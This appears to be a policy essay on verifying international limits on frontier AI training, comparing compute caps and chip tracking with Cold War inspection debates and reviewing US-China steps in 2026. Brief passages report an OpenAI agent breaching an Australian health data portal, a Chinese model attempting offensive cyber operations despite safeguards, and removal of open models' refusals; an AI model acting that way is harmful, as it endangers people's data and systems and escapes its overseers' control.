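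If a banned training run took a tenth of the chips' time and the operator disguised it with false entries, twenty random checks would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one false entry. If the run took only a hundredth of the time, the chance would fall to 18 per cent, and inspectors would need about 200 checks to raise it to 87 per cent. These figures assume that rerunning a false entry always exposes it. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem.

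Opening sites a few at a time protects secrets only if each site holds different ones. This would work less well for data centres than for missile zones, because a company may run copies of the same model in all its centres, and a thief among the inspectors could steal the model's weights in one visit. Baker and colleagues therefore insist on methods that analyse the data without showing it to the inspectors.

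Distributed training causes a second difficulty. Inspectors can count missiles zone by zone and add up the totals, but separate groups of perhaps 5,000 chips, each too small to attract attention, could train one large model together over a network. Inspectors who inspected one region at a time might find only modest clusters in each. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

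### Chips that nobody declares

Inspectors could check every declared data centre perfectly and still miss a hidden one, just as disarmament inspectors could miss retained arms. To verify any limit on a state's total stock of chips, they would therefore need to look beyond what the state had declared.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start with the makers' sales records and trace each batch. In 1961, Wiesner suggested something similar for missiles. The records would supply the starting total that Stassen and McCloy had found missing.

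The draft agreement of November 2025 goes furthest. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, want to prevent anyone from building *superintelligence*, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until it is safe. Their draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and officials would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

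States would register the biggest clusters first. The table combines the draft's schedule with the power that the chips alone would use.

| Chips in the cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to complete 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registration | Power used by the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | 70 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | 7 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | 700 kilowatts |
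| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | 70 kilowatts |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | 11 kilowatts |

The deadline for all but the largest clusters falls at about the time they could finish a banned run. The largest could finish one within hours, but they are also the hardest to hide. The schedule follows Wiesner's rule that inspection should match the danger. Its weak point is small clusters working together. Ten undeclared clusters of 100 chips each, linked efficiently, could complete a banned run in 12 days, while one alone would need 117.

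Smuggled chips may already form a hidden stock. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If a government ran 100,000 of them in one secret project for 100 days, they would perform more than 800 times as many operations as the ban allowed. Power lines and heat might reveal a single site of that size. A hundred sites of 1,000 chips each would be harder to notice but less efficient at training a model together.

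A small violation of an AI agreement would be much less dangerous than a small violation of a nuclear one. Scher and colleagues set their limit below the compute used for some models released by 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the limit. A state that secretly went slightly over the limit would therefore get a model no better than ones that were already public, at least while training methods stayed the same. One hidden atomic bomb could destroy a city, but a hidden chip can't train a frontier model without thousands of others.

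Training methods improve, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, after three years a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could do what once needed 27,000. Hidden chips would therefore become more useful over time, unlike hidden SS-20 missiles, which would have become less reliable.

For this reason the draft would also restrict research into better training methods, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. Inspectors cannot see a researcher thinking, so they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. The draft's supporters think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But interviews with those people would come very close to the most valuable secrets in the industry. Checking compliance would be harder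 to distinguish from espionage here than in any other part of the plan.

### The order in the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues also sketch a path from the present to their agreement, which they describe as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The first three of its six stages would go as follows:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, begin tracking chips and make limited declarations of what they find.
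2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential systems and the locations and capacity of their data centres, and give notice of very large training runs.
3. They negotiate the ban on large runs, the consolidation of chips and the research restrictions, and test ways to check how chips are being used.

Stages one and two consist almost entirely of transparency measures, though the promise about cyberattacks is a limit on use. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth stage. In the last two stages, the world solves the safety problems and then builds superintelligence carefully.

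This order resembles the American disclosure plan of 1952 and has the same weakness. A state could hand over its list of data centres in the second stage, and its rival could then refuse to negotiate in the third. The sketch includes no dates and no rule for when a stage ends. Disclosure would give away less now than in 1952, because satellites can already find most large data centres, but the reports would also cover what the systems could do and the hardware they ran on.

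The sketch also fits badly with the warning by Scher and colleagues that delay will spread chips more widely and may give governments time to build secret facilities. They think such facilities probably do not exist yet on a large scale. If the transparency stages took five years, inspectors would have much more to find at the end. The best defence of the slow path is that governments are not ready to accept the limits now, but some might accept the disclosures.

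Transparency and limits would begin together once the agreement took effect. States would report their clusters as the ban began, and authorities would spend up to two years finding the small ones. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that could amend the agreement only by consensus. Each would therefore have a veto, as each power would have had over the transition decision under the American rules of August 1962. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters. A government that left because it no longer trusted the others would be very unlikely to do that. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two governments could install switches in each other's clusters that would let either permanently shut down the other's chips.

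### Limits first, conditions later

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke asks how an agreement to cap training compute should end. He assumes that NATO's members and China have signed, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. The cap would take effect at the start, and a new organisation would spend the next five years working out the conditions under which states could safely raise it. The parties would then have to agree on those conditions. If they failed to, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

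Finke would put the cap first mainly because of speed. He compares the problem with the ozone layer, which was thinning slowly enough for governments to agree in 1985 to study the damage and set binding limits only later. AI is improving much faster, so he would start with the restriction and decide later how to relax it.

Finke's plan reverses the problem of the 1962 transition decision, where a government could have kept its weapons by withholding its vote. Under the plan, a government that refused every proposed condition and every extension would end the limit, so refusal would help whichever party most wanted to resume. Under a permanent limit, by contrast, any party that wanted to keep the limit could block its removal.

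Finke compared several conditions for ending an agreement, including a vote by experts, a period without serious incidents, progress in safety research and the creation of a single global project. He rated progress in safety research as the most accurate sign that the danger had fallen, but there is no agreed way to measure it. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but is a weak sign of whether the danger has fallen. He found no specific test for ending the agreement in any of the treaties he surveyed, including the 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

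Finke would let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and he wanted signatories to have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. Four months is also enough time for a signatory that has prepared secretly to get ahead. The agreement would therefore need good inspection from its first day, although he leaves the details to other researchers.

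### The steps of 2026

Governments and companies took several steps in the autumn of 2026. Nearly all those that two or more parties agreed on were transparency measures.

At a summit in Washington in September, President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*, 2026). They also began a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the White House's current term for AI. The next exchange was due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026; Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

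On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to use the dialogue to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would reveal testing methods, which are much less sensitive than results. According to the same article, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

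The incident channel requires even less of either side, since a government would disclose only what it chose to, after something had gone wrong. Two days before the leaders met again, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without an agreed definition of a serious incident, neither government could show that the other had failed to report one.

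After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This limits how AI is used, but not what either side may build. The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi's view that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". Neither account mentioned inspection. Other states could see when an army broke the poison gas ban that Gromyko had cited, but they could not see whether an officer had approved a strike or a computer had chosen it.

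BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, claiming that the leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but it comes from a news aggregator and is weaker evidence than Bessent's own account. It also quotes Trump as acknowledging that he and Xi had not discussed a specific definition of superintelligence, and two governments cannot verify a limit on something they have not defined.

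The only hard limit on compute between the United States and China is the US restriction on selling advanced chips to China, which Washington tightened shortly before the summit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* listed chips and export controls among the main remaining disputes, with another meeting expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States might sell chips it now withholds if inspection let it verify how buyers used them. China would then accept transparency in return for fewer limits, a bargain that the Cold War plans did not include.

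On 29 September, Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Outside auditing is a transparency measure. The internal controls might restrain a company, but the accord has no legal force.

"We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Embedded evaluators are a transparency measure, and coordinating the pace would be a limit. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

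| Step | Date in 2026 | Class | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | September | Transparency | Nobody, unless an incident became public |
| Super intelligence dialogue | September | Transparency | The other government, for whatever it is told |
| White House accord | September | Mainly transparency | Auditors |
| Embedded evaluators | September | Transparency | The evaluators, inside the company |
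| Humans in military decisions | November | Limit on use | Nobody from outside |
| Tighter American chip controls | November | Limit, imposed by one side | American officials and chip sellers |

Embedded evaluators are the closest of these to the American inspectors who watched the gates of the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. But those inspectors worked for a rival government, whereas an American company that admits an American evaluator reveals little to China and gives it little assurance.

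### The case against the nuclear comparison

Many researchers doubt that arms control is a good guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and collects the main objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than bomb material. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima had shown the danger of nuclear weapons in 1945.

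A more specific objection is that AI agreements would be hard to verify. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that arms inspectors relied on physical measurements that both sides' experts could repeat. The banned SS-20 missile and the lawful SS-25 looked alike from outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons from their warheads to tell them apart. No instrument can measure whether an AI model will cause harm. Researchers are studying what happens inside these models, but their methods do not yet give evidence that experts would generally accept.

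This objection is strong against rules on what a model can do but weaker against a cap on compute, because inspectors can count chips and measure their power. Hatz cites a 2023 study in which Baker argued that states could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification if they concentrated on chips and prepared early. But chips are only a proxy for danger, and the threefold yearly gain in efficiency makes them a worse proxy over time. If negotiators took three years to agree on a cap, developers could by then reach the same ability with about a twenty-seventh of the compute, whereas the missiles under negotiation in 1962 changed much more slowly.

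AI also has no equivalent to destroying a missile in front of witnesses. A state can delete a model but keep a copy on a drive, and no inspector could prove that it had not. The AI proposals therefore restrict future training and leave existing models in place. This makes them more like the test ban of 1963 and the launcher freeze of 1972 than the plans for general and complete disarmament, so lessons about how to sequence deep cuts apply to them only in part.

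Hatz replies to critics that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful without supplying a model to copy. The comparison can also show which policies are unlikely to work, partly through the differences between the two technologies. The dispute over whether inspection or reductions should come first applies to AI despite most of these differences, because it requires only two parties that fear both hidden capabilities and what inspectors might learn. Private ownership changes who holds the secrets, but a company that might lose its model to a competitor has as much reason to keep inspectors out as a general with twenty missiles.

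Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, since governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They recommend starting with confidence-building measures that reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits. The two governments have followed that order so far. Finke starts from the same uncertainty but argues for an early cap, because he thinks AI is moving too fast for governments to wait until they understand it.

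## Which order AI leaders and laggards would want

In 1962 the United States was ahead in long-range nuclear weapons, was the more open society and had less to lose from inspection. All three gave Washington a reason to ask for inspectors early, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. In AI, no one country has all three. American companies are ahead but keep their strongest models secret, while Chinese companies publish many of theirs.

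| | United States, 1962 | Soviet Union, 1962 | United States, 2026 | China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Ahead | Behind | Ahead | Behind |
| What outsiders can see without permission | Budgets, bases, public debate | Little, except from satellites | Large data centres, but not the weights of the strongest models | Large data centres and the weights of many leading models |
| What inspectors might expose | The positions of many missiles | How few missiles there were, and where | Training methods and model weights | Chip stocks, including smuggled chips |

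A rival that learns a training method can immediately copy it to build a better model, whereas a missile's position is useful only in an attack. AI is therefore closer to the situation in 1946, when the American secret was how to build a bomb. The American plan that year began with surveys of other countries' uranium and left sharing the bomb's design until last. An AI leader can likewise ask for inspection and still protect its own secrets for as long as possible.

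### Three predictions

The leader could again ask for inspection first and the laggard for a ban first. This would make sense if inspectors only counted chips and measured electricity. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that wants AI development to be safer. Washington would give away little by letting inspectors confirm this, and would learn whether China had hidden chips. Beijing would want to remove the American advantage before admitting inspectors.

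A percentage cut would preserve that advantage, while a low common cap on training would remove part of it. Suppose the leader has 160 units of compute and the laggard 10. If each gives up 30 per cent, they have 112 and 7, and the leader still has 16 times as much. If instead neither may use more than 10 units to train one model, the laggard can train a model as large as any of the leader's, though the leader could still use its other 150 units to run experiments and serve customers. A laggard would therefore prefer a low common cap to a percentage cut, much as Moscow preferred equal missile forces.

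The pattern could also reverse, with the leader guarding its secrets and the laggard welcoming disclosure. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, and three of those months come from training methods the laggard has not discovered. If inspectors leak the methods, the lead falls to four months. Inspectors in the laggard's laboratories would mostly find methods the leader already had. The wartime bomb project gives the leader some reason to worry about leaks. Hatz cites Ord's 2022 study of the project, which found that Soviet spies defeated the project's security and concluded that key ideas in AI would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos.

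Or the laggard could refuse both, because a freeze would make its disadvantage permanent and inspection would expose its weaknesses. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz also reviews, conclude that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not see a plan that locks in one country's AI lead as fair. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese laboratories face both export controls and a crackdown on *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. Inspectors who traced a laboratory's chips and data could show American officials which sources to cut off next. Khrushchev had a similar reason to hide how few missiles he had.

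### How big the lead is

Researchers usually measure the lead as the number of months since the leader first had a model as good as the laggard's best current one. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many tests into a single index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests skill at cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has its own set of tests. Others compare scores directly, as in the Bloomberg Intelligence analysis reported in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Some of these estimates compare countries, while others compare *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. The two comparisons overlap because Chinese companies make most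 of the best open-weight models.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
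| The Business Times | Best Chinese and American scores on one benchmark, October 2026 | 3 per cent |

The last figure looks much smaller than the others, but it measures something else. On LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 out of 100 and Anthropic's scored 83.4, so DeepSeek's model lost 14 per cent more points. A difference of two or three points near the top of a test can also take months to close. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found the gap had "effectively closed" by March, when the best American model led by 2.7 per cent. On Epoch's index, however, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

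Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag for open-weight models depends on a lenient rule. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open one scored higher in at least 5 per cent of resampled test results. When it required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also gives two reasons why the true gap may be wider. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones, and the leading American companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

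AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks on a computer network, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. But AISI had few long simulations, did not tune the open models for their best performance, and warned that its results could not show whether open models would match the big jump that two closed models had made in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a new estimate of six to seven months for cyber skills. That estimate used a different set of tests, so it does not prove that the gap widened again.

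Each party also has reasons to choose a measure that flatters it. On the tests DeepSeek selected and reported, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the American leaders, whereas CAISI, which had committed to its tests in advance, put the gap at eight months. CAISI is an American government body, but some of its tests were private, which makes them harder to train for. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, repeated the figure of 3 per cent. Khrushchev, too, was pleased when an American president called the two powers equal.

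These uncertainties affect how much a leader would risk by pausing. If the United States paused alone for three months, an eight-month lead would shrink to five months and a four-month lead to one. This assumes that China keeps going at full speed. 80,000 Hours disputes that, arguing that Chinese developers could not keep up without American help. If they depend on American chips and models, an American pause might slow them too.

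### What governments have asked for and accepted

American officials talk mostly about their country's lead over China. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former chief adviser on AI, as saying the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Trump does not want to share American technology with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Yet his government has accepted a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China.

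Public accounts of the 2026 summits mention no American request to inspect Chinese data centres, so the old pattern has not returned on the American side. Fear of having to admit Chinese inspectors in exchange would explain this, as the reversed pattern predicts. But Washington also has less need to ask than it had in 1962, because it can restrict China's chip supply without a treaty and test many Chinese models without permission, since their developers publish the weights. American and British officials tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, this way, and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Like satellite photographs, published weights reveal the finished product, but they don't show how many chips the developer used or what it is building next.

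China has asked for a different forum more than for a different order of steps, and it has accepted the same two measures as Washington. In September its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said Beijing was ready to continue its AI dialogue with the United States and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Soviet Union also preferred to work through the United Nations, but it proposed a draft treaty banning the bomb, whereas Guo did not call for a ban on large training runs.

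This fits the prediction that a laggard will refuse both limits and inspection, but doesn't confirm it, because neither government is known to have formally offered the other a cap or inspections. China may simply expect to win. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, said China was close enough to believe it could catch up. A government that believes this would reject a freeze even if it trusted the inspectors. Baker and colleagues also note that Beijing had retreated from stricter rules at home while Chinese commentators argued that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. In the United States, lobbyists defeated a push for regulation by arguing that strict rules would give China the advantage. Both sides thus cited competition as a reason to avoid limits, which explains their resistance more simply than any theory about order does.

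Even the incident channel raises a question of order, because a government cannot warn its rival about an accident that a company has hidden from it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on.

States without frontier developers have much less to lose. Inspectors in American and Chinese laboratories would not expose these states' secrets, and a cap on the largest training runs would not restrict anything they are building. They should want both measures soon, as Burma and Nigeria wanted an early end to the nuclear danger in 1962. They also have a direct interest in warnings about AI incidents. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, but Australia has no place in a channel between Washington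 and Beijing.

So far, these states have obtained mostly information. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, but neither can inspect a laboratory or limit anyone. Some of these states may also oppose limits because they hope to build frontier models themselves. Hatz describes a common criticism that plans run by a club of advanced states would divide the world into permanent haves and have-nots. Critics have long said the same of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

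### What companies have asked for and accepted

An American laboratory has to worry about leaks to competing companies as well as to China, so it is very important who the inspector is.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, tested this. Companies that sign it give regulators information about their models, and those with the most powerful models also assess severe risks and report serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a simpler way to comply with a law that applies to them whether or not they sign.

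- Anthropic and OpenAI signed the whole code. Both have since promised to admit outside evaluators as well.
- Google signed, while warning that requirements that exposed trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. This is the clearest case of a leader worrying about what inspection would reveal.
- xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and said that other parts of the code would harm innovation.
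- Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law.

All five companies later signed the voluntary White House accord, so they have accepted more disclosure than limits, as long as the information goes to a regulator or a chosen evaluator and not to a competitor. Anthropic's position looks most like the old American one, since its chief executive proposed bringing in evaluators before coordinating the pace of development, and the company has committed only to the evaluators. But Anthropic has also argued for strict controls on chip exports to China, so it wants inspection first for itself and its American rivals, and immediate limits on Chinese companies.

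Being behind was not the only factor in refusing the code. If Meta and xAI had weaker models than the leaders, they had less to protect, and under the reversed pattern they should have welcomed disclosure. Meta instead objected to the cost and reach of the rules, which can matter more to a company than the order of two international measures.

Open-weight developers already publish their models' weights, which other developers guard most closely, but limits on release would be a problem for them. AISI points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that others can often remove the model's built-in refusals. A rule that required those safeguards would in effect ban the publication of dangerous models. A rule that required test results would burden open-weight developers much less. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging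 Face, a company that hosts open models, argues that a defence developed against one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same article reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk did not yet cover open ones, so the government was asking for transparency from the leaders first and not from the developers whose models cannot be withdrawn.

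Companies often close their models as they improve, which suggests that openness is partly a laggard's strategy. In Epoch AI's data, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 but released Muse Spark in April 2026 without them. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and released the much stronger GPT-5 two days later as a closed model. Alibaba, which has published many of its Qwen models, kept the weights of Qwen 3.6 Plus. Companies also have commercial reasons for these choices, since it is hard to charge for something that anyone can download.

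### If the gap closed or the lead changed hands

A laggard's view of inspection can change, as the Soviet Union's did. Moscow accepted satellite checks once it had too many silos for an attacker to destroy at once, but it admitted inspectors to its missile bases only under Gorbachev, long after it had caught up. Catching up made it less dangerous to be observed, but on-site inspection also required a change in politics.

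China might follow a similar path. If it had enough chips of its own, counting them would no longer reveal a dependence that Washington could exploit, and a freeze would no longer leave it behind. It could then accept checks on chips and data centres well before it let anyone into its laboratories. It would still have reason to hide its training methods, since even equal rivals could gain from each other's discoveries.

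Equality could also make the United States more willing to accept limits. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. There is a faint sign of a similar shared interest in AI. Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent suggested the dialogue could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. But close rivals have more reason to hurry, because a few months' work could put either ahead. A hidden training run would also matter more between equals than when one side has a wide lead.

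A wider gap would make the two sides' preferences differ more. Ahmed reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Beijing would then have more to gain from a low common cap and more to lose from a freeze, while Washington would feel less pressure to accept either. Finke, who assumes an American lead of about seven months, argues that a larger lead would also change the terms for ending an agreement. With a large lead, a country mainly concerned with risk could wait for accurate evidence that AI had become safer, even if that evidence was hard to verify. With a small lead, it would have more reason to insist on a condition that both sides could check.

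If China took the lead, its companies would have more reason to stop publishing model weights. If they stopped, American testers could no longer examine new Chinese models in the same way. The United States might then ask for inspectors again, as it did in 1946, but this time because it was behind. China would probably refuse, because it would have methods to protect and its government discloses little. It also couldn't argue, as the American government once did, that its own society was already open.
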